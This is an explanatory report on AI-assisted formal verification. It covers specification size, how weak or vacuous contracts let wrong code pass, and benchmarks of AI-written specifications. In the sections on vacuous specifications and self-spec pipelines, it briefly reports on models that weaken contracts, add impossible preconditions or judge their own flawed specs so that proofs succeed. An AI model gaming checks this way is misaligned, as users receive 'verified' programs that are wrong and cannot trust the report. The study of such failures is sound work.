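#### What the cJSON harness covers

cJSON is a library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. It has 4,002 lines of code. With a proof of typical size, that comes to about 150 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert, a C compiler that people verified by hand. The difference comes partly from how AI agents write and partly from proving things about machine code, which is far more detailed than source code.

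The specification looks much shorter when one existing test stands in for 4,002 lines, but Lim and colleagues found that the cJSON harness calls only 6.5% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. The average across the 29 libraries they examined was 22.1%. These percentages somewhat understate the value of a harness, because one call to a parsing function can run a lot of internal code, and the functions that read untrusted data are the ones most worth proving. Still, a theorem about the harness covers only the calls the harness makes.

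Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 19-line library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The read function is supposed to limit each request to the bytes that remain. By mistake, it limits the request to the total size of the stream. With a stream of 64 bytes and two requests for 40, this happens:

| Call | Bytes already read | Bytes remaining | Limit in the code | Bytes the code copies |
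|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 64 | 40 |

The fuzz harness for this library is 9 lines long and reads once, when the bytes remaining equal the total size. The theorem about the harness is true and the proof is valid, but an ordinary program that reads twice would trigger a bug in which the second read runs 16 bytes past the end of the data.

Their remedy is a longer harness that uses its input bytes to choose which function to call next, so that every legal sequence of calls corresponds to some input. It skips illegal calls, such as reading from a closed stream. It is impossible to prove that this harness never fails with the faulty library, so attempting the proof would expose the bug. The new harness has about 50 lines, including comments, which makes it more than twice as long as the library.

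Lim and colleagues used AI agents to build such harnesses for 29 libraries, raising the average share of functions covered from 22.1% to 89.3%. They reviewed the harnesses by hand and found that this took little effort. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly. They haven't proved any of the new theorems, but have published the harnesses as challenges for others. These proofs should be harder, since the agent has to find an invariant that holds after any sequence of calls.

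### The sizes side by side

Other projects from 2026 also give figures that don't show how long the specification is. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption code written in Rust, in 125,000 lines of Lean. That count excludes the theorem statements and definitions, which a person would need to read. The security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* comes to 77,700 lines of SPARK, but SPARK contracts sit inside the source code, so the total doesn't separate the two. A proof listed by Lean about the Move borrow checker, which enforces memory rules in a language for blockchain programs, took one researcher and Claude 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months.

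| Project | Specification | Code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | About 26,000 lines, including the processor model | Small program linked with libsignal, as machine code | About 6.5 million lines |
| OSS-Verify, all libraries | 239 existing harnesses and a shared machine model | 123 libraries, as machine code | About 180 million lines |
| OSS-Verify, cJSON | Existing harness and the same machine model | 4,002 lines | About 600,000 lines, if typical |
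| Rust cryptography | Outside the published count | Rust source | 125,000 lines |
| SPARK security software | Inside the code | 77,700 lines | 49,280 separate conditions for the prover |
| Move borrow checker | Inside the proof | Existing checker, modelled in Lean | 39,000 lines |

Among these, only the Signal project gives a line count for everything a person has to trust.

*Why Lean?* (2026), a set of notes by a programmer, cites a paper called Lean Atlas for the general estimate that 95% to 99% of a Lean project needs no human review if the reader trusts Lean's checking and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics. Reading would then be 20 to 100 times faster. The exact share depends on how much of the project consists of definitions. In the Galois researcher's project on concurrent programs, definitions made up more than 60% of the code, so the speedup was less than a factor of two. These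 savings are relative to reading the whole Lean development, including proofs, and don't show how much longer it would have taken to read the program.

### Why some specifications stay short

Some properties take the same space to specify however large the program is. One is that the program never crashes. Another, for a parser (a program that turns text into structured data), is that printing any value as text and then parsing that text returns the original value. This round-trip property takes one line, but it doesn't specify what the parser does with invalid text.

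Cryptography benefits from a large gap between what the code computes and how. Many encryption schemes multiply two numbers of 256 bits and take the remainder after division by a fixed prime $p$. The postcondition is

$$r = a \cdot b \bmod p$$

A typical processor multiplies 64 bits at a time, so fast code splits each number into pieces, multiplies the pieces, handles the carries and finds the remainder with a method specific to $p$. Any of these steps can go wrong, but none of them appear in the specification, so programmers can make the code longer and faster without giving the reviewer more to read.

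The reviewer also doesn't need to read the contracts of internal functions, because if one is too weak for the functions that rely on it, the proofs of those functions fail. That leaves only the contracts at the outer edge of the program and the definitions they use. This makes the VeruSAGE figure of 496 lines of specification for a single task somewhat less discouraging, since most VeruSAGE tasks concern functions deep inside a larger system.

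It follows that the length of a specification should depend on how many functions the program offers to the outside and how complicated the promises are, and much less on the length of the code. The libraries that Lim and colleagues examined roughly fit this. Their agents extracted the rules about the order in which other programs may call each library's functions, such as "open before you read". The largest library, with 144,883 lines, has two such rules, while another, less than a tenth of that size, has 33. Besides following these rules, a harness has to call each function with suitable arguments, which is why OpenSSL's 2,000 functions were too many.

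Sometimes a program can generate the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translation from Rocq to Lean. Given any Rocq source file, a tool produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, and AI models then write the translation and the proof. A person can check the tool once instead of checking a new specification for each file. Theorem argues that the approach also applies beyond translation, because much of the work on a growing codebase rearranges existing features without changing what they do. The specification for the new code is then that it behaves like the old code. This seems right for rewrites and optimisations, but it preserves the old program's bugs, and a new feature has no old code to match.

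### Software without a short specification

Business rules often leave no gap between what and how. Suppose a shop charges 12 euros for delivery to islands, nothing for members or for orders of at least 50 euros, and 5 euros otherwise. In Dafny:

```dafny
method Fee(total: int, island: bool, member: bool) returns (fee: int)
  ensures island ==> fee == 12
  ensures !island && (member || total >= 50) ==> fee == 0
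  ensures !island && !member && total < 50 ==> fee == 5
{
  if island { fee := 12; }
  else if member || total >= 50 { fee := 0; }
  else { fee := 5; }
}
```

The contract and the code are each three lines long and contain the same rules. The most likely mistake is a misunderstanding, for instance if the shop meant members on islands to get free delivery too. A reviewer could spot this in either version, and the proof doesn't help find it. Real tax or insurance software has thousands of rules like these, and a complete specification would be about as long as a plainly written program. Whenever the rules changed, someone would have to change both.

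A short specification can still cover part of such a program. One line could require that adding items to an order never raises the delivery fee, even if the shop had a hundred rules. That line would catch some mistakes in the rules, but it would also allow a fee of 1,000 euros on every order.

User interfaces are harder still. A specification can require that every button has a label and that pressing Cancel leaves an order unchanged, but not that a new customer finds the page easy to use, because that isn't a fact about the program's inputs and outputs. The same is true of whether a search engine puts the most useful page first or whether a game is fun. Programmers could pick a measurable substitute, such as a limit on the number of fields in a form, but a form with few fields can still be confusing. A longer specification wouldn't solve this, because people judge these programs by using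 them and often don't know what they want until they see it.

### Effort per line

Even when a specification is short, each line may take much longer to write and check than a line of code. When the cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalise a research paper in Lean, most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of iterations (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*). A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean.

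The dozens of iterations are a reason to distrust a simple line count. If a line of specification takes ten times as long to check as a line of code, a specification a tenth as long saves no time. At that rate, checking the 26,000 trusted lines of the Signal proofs would take as long as checking 260,000 lines of ordinary code. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the real ratio surely varies with the reader and the subject.

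Succinct still found that checking Claude's statements was much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand, and an audit page showing the Lean source next to the English theorem statements made it easier again. *The Prover Is the Judge* estimates that supervising its agent costs a twentieth to a fortieth as much as verifying the software by hand, although the proofs missed several critical defects. Both comparisons are with experts who would otherwise have done the mathematics themselves. Most software never had that scrutiny, and the alternative to checking a specification is a colleague reading the code for an hour or nobody reading it.

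For most programs, the practical choice is therefore which parts to specify. In an online shop, "no customer pays twice for one order" is a short specification for code that may be long and intricate, with retries, timeouts and several servers, so this is where a proof saves the most reading. The specification for delivery fees is as long as the code, and the page layout has no specification. If an AI system writes all three, someone still has to check the fee rules line by line and look at the page.

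## How wrong code can satisfy a specification

A verifier checks code against its specification, not against what the user wanted. If the specification allows a wrong output, the verifier will accept a program that produces it. Treating the user's intent and the specification as two sets shows exactly when this can happen.

Let $I$ be the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ such that the user would accept output $y$ for input $x$. If an input should never occur, the user doesn't care what the program does with it, so $I$ contains every pair with that input. A specification with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$ permits its own set of pairs:

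$$S = \{(x, y) : P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)\}$$

A pair is in $S$ if $y$ satisfies the postcondition or $x$ violates the precondition. A specification is faithful if $S = I$. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness the same way, except that its sets leave out inputs that should never occur.

A specification is too weak if $S$ contains a pair that is not in $I$. Code can then produce an output the user doesn't want and still pass verification. For example, a contract for the largest element of a list is too weak if it requires only an upper bound, because it permits 1000 for [5, 3, 7]. A specification is too strong if $I$ contains a pair that is not in $S$, so code with an acceptable output can fail verification. A specification can be both too weak and too strong.

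### Why preconditions work backwards

A stricter postcondition makes a contract stronger, but a stricter precondition makes it weaker. To see why, write $P^*$ and $Q^*$ for the conditions the user intended. The specification can't be too weak if both of these hold:

$$P^*(x) \Rightarrow P(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(x, y) \Rightarrow Q^*(x, y)$$

Suppose the specification permits $(x, y)$ and the user cares about $x$, so $P^*(x)$ is true. Then $P(x)$ is also true, and because the specification permits the pair, $Q(x, y)$ must be true. This implies $Q^*(x, y)$, so the user accepts $y$. With both arrows reversed, the same argument shows that the specification can't be too strong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use these four implications in *VerusEval* to compare AI-written contracts with reference contracts. They point out that the implications are slightly stricter than necessary, because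 two postconditions may differ only on inputs that the precondition rules out.

To illustrate all four ways of going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues use a program that searches a sorted list for a number `k`. The program should return the leftmost position of `k`, counting from zero, or −1 if `k` is absent.

| Fault in the specification | Example | Effect on the specification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | It excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Too weak: verified code may return anything for a list with repeats |
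| The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted | It admits [3, 2, 3] | Too strong: the code must also work on unsorted lists |
| The postcondition accepts any position where `k` occurs | For 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it accepts position 3 as well as 1 | Too weak: the code may miss the leftmost position |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | For 24 in the same list, it accepts no answer | Too strong: no program can meet it |

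Because the specification doesn't require the list to be sorted, the verifier rejects the obvious program, a binary search, which repeatedly looks at the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it. If it looks for 2 in [3, 2, 3], it finds a 2 in the middle, checks whether there is an earlier one, finds only a 3 and returns −1, although the right answer is position 1. A program that reads the list from left to right would pass. An AI system that has to produce verifiable code could therefore deliver this slower program, and the user might never learn that the missing requirement was the reason.

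Failed proofs tend to reveal when a specification is too strong but not when it is too weak, so weakness is the more dangerous error. Even a specification that is too strong can go unnoticed if the code happens to satisfy the extra requirement. For example, a contract might require results in ascending order when the user would accept any order. A program that sorts its results will pass verification, and the extra requirement causes a problem only when someone tries to replace that program with a faster one that doesn't sort.

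Many papers call these properties "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which. In Lahiri's usage, a sound specification accepts all correct behaviour and a complete one rejects incorrect behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues use the words the other way round. Wang and colleagues agree with them on postconditions, but call a precondition that excludes valid inputs unsound, while Agarwal and colleagues and *VeriContest* (2026) call it incomplete. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this ambiguity.

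### The common elements of two lists

Even expert reviewers can miss a weak specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a dataset of small Dafny programs in which GPT-4 had written many of the contracts along with the code. The dataset's creators had reviewed each contract by hand and labelled it wrong, weak or strong. One task was to find the elements that two arrays share, and GPT-4 wrote a contract equivalent to this one:

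```dafny
method Shared(a: array<int>, b: array<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> (x in a[..] && x in b[..])
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
```

`x in a[..]` means that `x` occurs somewhere in `a`, and `|r|` is the length of the result `r`. The contract requires that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that no element repeat. The reviewers labelled the contract strong.

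Take the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share 4 and 5:

| Result | Every element is in both arrays | No repeats | Contract | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [5, 4] | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | No | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 4] | Yes | No | Rejects | Rejects |

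The empty list satisfies the contract for any two arrays because it has no elements that could break either condition. A method whose whole body is `r := [];` would therefore verify.

The fault is the arrow `==>`. It requires anything in the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require anything in both arrays to be in the result. Replacing it with `<==>`, which means "if and only if", adds the missing direction:

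```dafny
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> (x in a[..] && x in b[..])
```

Now [4] and the empty list fail because 5 is in both arrays but not in the result. [4, 5] and [5, 4] still pass.

The reviewers probably missed this because both of GPT-4's lines are true of the right answer, [4, 5]. Finding the error requires looking for a wrong answer that also passes. Lahiri found it with a program that checked altered outputs, such as [4] and [5], against the contract.

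Two other contracts labelled strong had similar gaps. The contract for a method that removes the elements of one array from another had the same one-way implication. The contract for finding the largest difference between any two elements of a list required the result to be at least as large as every difference, but not to equal one of them, so a huge number would pass.

A common mistake in contracts for functions that select an element is to leave out the requirement that the result come from the input. Wang and colleagues describe a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. Its AI-written contract fixed the length of the result but didn't require the result to be in the collection, so for the collection {[1, 2], [3]} it permits [9]. They found the same gap in a reference contract for the minimum of an array. According to a comment in the file, the gap came from the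 translation from Dafny to Verus. Unlike the reference, all 11 AI-written contracts that Verus accepted for that task required the minimum to be an element of the array.

### Specifications that almost any program satisfies

Some specifications are so weak that they are vacuous. The simplest case is a method with no postcondition. Dafny still checks that such a method stays within the bounds of its arrays and finishes, but it doesn't check the result. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that this can happen unintentionally. They reran a published system that has a language model write programs in Dafny before converting them to Python. Its template gives the model a method without a postcondition and puts the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny tests when the program runs but assumes to be true during verification. On one set of simple problems,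 Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs, and 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

A specification can also include a postcondition that requires nothing. For example, Ganguly and colleagues' system proved a theorem with the postcondition `True` about a function that rearranges one array to follow the order of another. The theorem establishes that the function returns some array instead of crashing, as long as the inputs aren't too long. This guarantee is useful and matches the theorem's name, which ends in "totality", but Ganguly and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't constrain the contents of the returned array.

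Other postconditions look more informative than they are. One contract in the dataset Lahiri studied, for a method that counts certain substrings, requires only that the count be at least zero, so a method that always returns 0 satisfies it.

In Vempaty and colleagues' example, a name makes the weakness harder to see. A method that should return the maximum of a list has the postcondition `MaxCorrect`, which sounds right but is defined as "the result is at least zero". The method returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] and verifies. If the list can contain negative numbers, this contract is also too strong, since it forbids the right answer for [−3, −5]. A file can also define `MaxCorrect` correctly but never mention it in the method's contract, which is just as bad because the definition then has no effect.

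Any code satisfies a contract whose precondition no input meets, because the postcondition then never applies. When a model writes the contract, the tool has to check for this, because `requires(false)` is an easy way to make a proof succeed. *KaPilot* (2026), which uses a language model to write specifications for the Rust verifier Kani, therefore tests for unsatisfiable preconditions.

An impossible precondition is rarely as obvious as `false`. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, which deliberately includes mathematical errors. A model had to translate the claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The claim is false, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x, which gives 45. The model wrote:

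```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number. The natural powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no `x` satisfies the hypothesis `h`, and Lean will accept a proof of the false conclusion. Each part of the statement matches the English sentence, but that sentence doesn't say what kind of number `x` is, and the error comes from choosing `ℕ`.

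Tolmach and Klaus also warn about properties that hold only because the program never reaches the situation they cover. A rule such as "only the owner can smash the piggy bank" is true of a program that never lets anyone smash it. The contract needs a second rule requiring that the owner's attempt succeed.

### Sorting without keeping the elements

The best-known weak specification in teaching is probably a contract for sorting:

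```dafny
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
```

This contract requires the array to be in ascending order at the end, but doesn't require it to contain the same numbers as before. An exercise from Princeton University has students fill the array with zeros and prove that this meets the contract. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* has a loop that sets each `a[i]` to `i`. Either program turns [5, 3, 7] into a sorted array that is useless to the user. The method needs `modifies a` to sort the array in place, but that line also lets it overwrite the contents with unrelated values.

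The usual repair adds a second postcondition:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
```

`old` refers to the value before the method ran. A multiset records how many times each element occurs but not the order. An ordinary set ignores repeats, so a specification that used one would allow the method to turn [5, 3, 5] into [3, 3, 5], which is sorted and contains the same two distinct numbers.

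Some users need more than this. A bubble-sort exercise in a dataset on Hugging Face sorts only part of an array, so its contract also requires the rest to stay unchanged. Someone who sorts a customer list by city may also expect customers in the same city to stay in their previous order. This is called stable sorting, and its contract is more complicated still, according to University of Washington course material.

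### Missing assumptions and faulty definitions

In longer specifications, errors often lie further from the contract itself. Agarwal and colleagues had models write specifications for problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. In one, the program must take a list of $n$ rectangles and find a point that lies in at least $n-1$ of them. The problem statement guarantees that such a point exists. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates of each rectangle but left out this guarantee. Three rectangles stacked with gaps between them then count as a valid input, although no point lies in two of them. No output can satisfy a faithful postcondition for that input, so no program can meet the contract.

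When a proof keeps failing, the natural reaction is to loosen the postcondition or restrict the inputs until it succeeds. A person or model that misjudges the cause can turn a specification that was too strong into one that is too weak. Adding the missing guarantee is the right repair here only because the problem statement contains it.

Faulty helper definitions are especially easy for readers to miss, because the contract that uses them may be fine. Another Codeforces problem asks for a way to divide a range of whole numbers into pairs with no common divisor above 1. For 3 to 6, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6) work. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper to check each pair, but the helper only tested that the two numbers weren't both even. It accepts (3, 6), even though both numbers are divisible by 3, so a program that pairs 3 with 6 and 4 with 5 could be verified.

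In another problem, the task was to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of $\text{perimeter}^2/\text{area}$. The same model wrote a correct function for comparing two rectangles by this measure but didn't use it, and the postcondition only required that the sticks form a rectangle. It accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, when the sticks also allowed a 1 by 1 square, with a value of 16. A reader who skimmed the file and saw the comparison function could easily assume that the contract required the smallest value.

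A helper can also make a specification too strong. In a problem about counting the whole-number points covered by a set of circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro specified the answer through a long calculation that split the circles into horizontal strips, sorted them, merged the overlaps and added up the lengths. This was in effect a second program, and it had a bug. For a circle of radius 2 around 0 and a circle of radius 1 around 1, the smaller circle lies inside the larger one, so the answer is 13, but the specification rejected that answer. Claude Opus 4.6 found a simpler description, which uses the fact that the covered points at each horizontal position extend equally far above and below the axis. The specification then only needs the greatest height at each position.

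### Requests that were ambiguous from the start

A specification can also be wrong because the request is ambiguous. One of the Python programming tasks examined in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) is to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the task's author wanted [1, 3, 4], but the request could also mean [1, 2, 3, 4]. Each reading gives a different set $I$, and a specification faithful to the wrong reading permits the unwanted list and forbids the wanted one. A model that picks the wrong reading may translate it into logic perfectly. Comparing the specification with the request won't reveal the mistake, since the two agree.

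Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification fits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, which makes it hard to settle with a programming language. For this task, it depends on what one person had in mind. When GPT-4 kept one copy of each number in the Dafny version, the reviewers could label its contract wrong because the task came with examples of the expected output.

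An ambiguous request also differs from one where the user doesn't care which result they get. A user who asks for the shared elements of two arrays may be equally happy with [4, 5] and [5, 4]. Both pairs then belong to $I$, and a faithful specification permits both. The user who asks to remove duplicates wants one particular result but hasn't said which. A specification that permitted both results would be too weak, because code that returned the unwanted one would still satisfy it.

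Endres and colleagues show two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for the request, one for each reading. Each makes clear which reading the model chose, but neither is a full specification:

| Postcondition | Reading | Unwanted results it permits for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| The input and the result have the same number of distinct values | Keep one copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], [7, 8, 9, 10] |
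| Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Drop every number that has duplicates | [], [1] |

For the reading that drops every number that repeats, Lahiri's 2026 essay adds the converse condition, that every number occurring exactly once in the input must be in the result. This rules out [] and [1]. It still permits [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result. Adding a third condition, that the result contain no repeats, leaves only [1, 3, 4] and the same numbers in any other order, such as [4, 3, 1]. The request also doesn't say whether order matters, so somebody has to ask the user.

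## How faithful AI-written specifications are

If a request is ambiguous, a model in a fully automatic pipeline picks one interpretation without asking the user and builds everything on it. The model turns the plain-language request into a contract, writes code to meet it, writes the proof, and repairs the code or the proof until the verifier accepts them. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "self-spec" because the model never sees any specification except its own. The user receives a program labelled "verified" and may never look at the contract.

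A verifier checks the code against the contract, so it can catch a misreading of the request only if the misreading is in one and not the other. Suppose a certain request is misread one time in five, always in the same way. If one author writes the contract and another independently writes the code, both read the request correctly 64% of the time and both misread it 4% of the time. In the other 32% of cases they disagree, and the verifier rejects the code. About 6% of the accepted programs (4 out of 68) are then wrong. If a single model reads the request once and uses that reading for both, the verifier still catches slips in the code, such as a loop that stops one step early, but it catches no misreadings, and 20% of the accepted programs are wrong.

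Using a second model may help less than this arithmetic suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, cites a study in which the mistakes in AI-written checks were tightly clustered, while people's mistakes were spread widely. It also cites a chip-design pipeline in which a second AI agent, meant to revise the first one's work, let errors through. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found a similar effect within one model. Tests that the model wrote after seeing faulty code often repeated the fault, and they caught fewer bugs than tests written independently. A contract plays the same role as a test here, so the same thing probably happens to contracts.

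Repair can make a specification less faithful if the model may edit it. *SkillForge* (2026), a system for generating verified Dafny programs, includes a repair prompt for programs that Dafny rejects because their specifications are too weak. The prompt tells the model to leave the code alone and change only the `requires` and `ensures` lines. This is reasonable when a helper method's postconditions are too weak for the code that calls it. But the prompt also suggests adding preconditions that the request implies, and the model decides which those are. If the code is at fault, a precondition that excludes the failing inputs removes the error message without fixing the code.

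### Verified programs with little or no specification

Vempaty and colleagues reran a published Dafny system, as mentioned in the last section, and measured how fully its verified programs were specified. Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayajula published the original system in 2025, and it uses Dafny as an intermediate language between the request and the final Python program. Vempaty and colleagues copied the original prompt word for word, used Claude Opus 4.7, and generated ten programs for each problem in three sets of Python exercises.

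The first check was whether a program had any postcondition, and the second was whether it had one tied to a defined specification. The second check assumes that a pipeline keeps its specification in a separate file, with named definitions such as `MaxCorrect`. A program passes this check if at least one of its `ensures` lines uses one of those names.

| Problem set | Programs written | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a defined specification | Written programs that pass the tests |
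|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

The 1.9% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a contract that uses no named definition isn't necessarily empty. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` completely specifies a method that doubles a number, but it would fail the check. Conversely, a postcondition that uses a definition which is always true would pass. Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the model or the original system, since the model copied the shape of the prompt's example.

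The first and last percentages in each row support that complaint, even without checking names. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92.2% of the programs, but only 55.2% passed the tests.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval and by 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other two sets. The model may have added postconditions mainly on harder problems, so the gap doesn't show that writing them lowers the pass rate.

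#### A stricter pipeline

The same researchers built a pipeline called VCG, in which separate Opus 4.7 agents plan the program, write the Dafny specification, write the code and prove it. VCG counts a component as verified only if its postcondition refers to the specification, so every verified component necessarily passes the check that 98% of the HumanEval programs failed. Dafny then translates the components into Rust, and hidden tests check the Rust code.

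| Problem set | Attempts | Fully verified | Fully verified but failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak specification is the most obvious explanation when a verified program fails a test, but the translation into Rust, the code that passes data to the program, or the test itself might also be faulty, and a correct program can run out of time. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the 353 failures by cause, so the two percentages are upper limits on the share of programs that failed because of their specifications.

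A program can be right when its specification is wrong, so testing the program doesn't show whether the specification is faithful. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. These checks compare the precondition with a reference and run the postcondition on right and wrong answers. The other 781 programs were verified against contracts that failed a check. If a user trusted such a contract and later had the program rewritten for speed, the new program could be wrong and still verify.

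### Testing specifications without any code

It is easier to measure how well models write specifications when they don't also have to write code or proofs. In the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, the source of many of the faulty contracts in the last section, a model writes only a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 tasks from Codeforces. For each task, it gets the problem statement, Verus documentation, a worked example, three sample tests, 75 minutes and $2.50 worth of computing.

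Grading relies on four groups of test cases:

| Test cases | A faithful specification | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | accepts them | 80 |
| Invalid inputs | rejects them | 21 |
| Right answers | accepts them | 78 |
| Wrong answers | rejects them | 55 |

The first and third groups include the contest's official tests. The other two are harder to find, since contest organizers have no reason to publish wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues took them from "hacks" on Codeforces, where a competitor tries to break someone else's solution by submitting an input for it. If the site rejects the input for breaking the problem's rules, it becomes an invalid input for the benchmark. If the site accepts the input and the program gets it wrong, the program's output becomes a wrong answer. These cases are realistic because people made them to catch mistakes in programs that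 had already passed the official tests.

A Verus specification is a logical statement and normally can't run. For each test case, the grader first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can't prove either, the grader compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it on the case. A condition such as "for every position below `n`" becomes a loop over those positions. Agarwal and colleagues had to extend an existing Verus feature to make this work for sets, maps and nested conditions. They didn't require a proof that the compiled version matches the original, since they use it only for testing.

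A specification succeeds only if it handles every case in all four groups correctly.

| Model | Correct on all four groups | Correct on valid inputs and right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the two columns is the share of specifications that accept everything they should but also accept something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that is almost a fifth of the tasks. These specifications would look fine to anyone who tried them on ordinary examples, and the three sample tests the model could check against were all cases that a specification should accept.

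The last three models in the table, which have open weights, often wrote specifications that didn't compile, a failure that has little to do with understanding the problem. Most of the tasks are feasible, because for at least 86% of them one or more of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems it failed to specify. Among the problems it specified incorrectly, Agarwal and colleagues found 187 that had a single right answer for every input and for which they also had the model's attempts at a program. It had solved 153 of these (82%) in Python. Part of the difference may be that models have seen far more Python than Verus. A specification also has to exclude every wrong answer, whereas a program only has to produce a right one. And it has to state any promise the problem makes, for example that a suitable point always exists, which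 a program can rely on without mentioning.

#### Language models as judges

Asking a language model whether a specification matches the request takes less effort. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. Of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, it marked 49 (26%) as correct. A model that judges its own specification may well repeat the misreading of the request that made the specification wrong.

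A judge that didn't write the specification can also misjudge whether it is faithful. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out that showing the judge the request biases it, because a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the contract to describe sorting. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 362 pairs of a requirement and a Dafny contract, 182 of them deliberately mismatched. Dafny verified all the mismatched programs, so only the judge could catch them. Sonnet wrongly disputed 20% of the faithful contracts. Where the researchers had altered the requirement, it missed about a quarter of the mismatches.

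#### When the grader is too weak

Low scores can also come from the grading. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05%, far below the Codeforces results. But a specification counted only if a language model could write a machine-checked proof for each of the problem's test cases, of which there were hundreds on average. When the researchers put specifications written by human experts through the same step, the most successful prover, again Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed it for only 30.49% of them. Even perfectly faithful AI-written specifications could therefore hardly have scored much higher.

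### Contracts written for existing code

Models also write contracts for existing code, which gives them something to copy. In the largest study of this kind, *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 Verus files from five models and four workflows on 762 small tasks. Each workflow produced a contract and a proof. The models are fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, so the absolute scores matter less than the gap between how often Verus accepts the files and how good the contracts are.

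Verus accepted about half of the files. For 7,081 accepted files, the researchers then checked whether the contract was vacuous, whether it handled a set of test cases correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract.

| Result | Share of accepted files |
|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 42.3% |
| Failed a test case or was provably vacuous | about 24% |
| Failed only because Verus couldn't prove a match with the reference | about 29% |
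| Not flagged, but some checks didn't finish | about 4% |

Some of the 58% may be correct, because Verus can fail to prove that two equivalent contracts match, and the reference contract can itself be wrong. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious-looking reference contracts and found likely defects in 36, including the one for the minimum function described earlier. A fair reading is that roughly a quarter of the accepted contracts were demonstrably off and that the status of another third is unclear.

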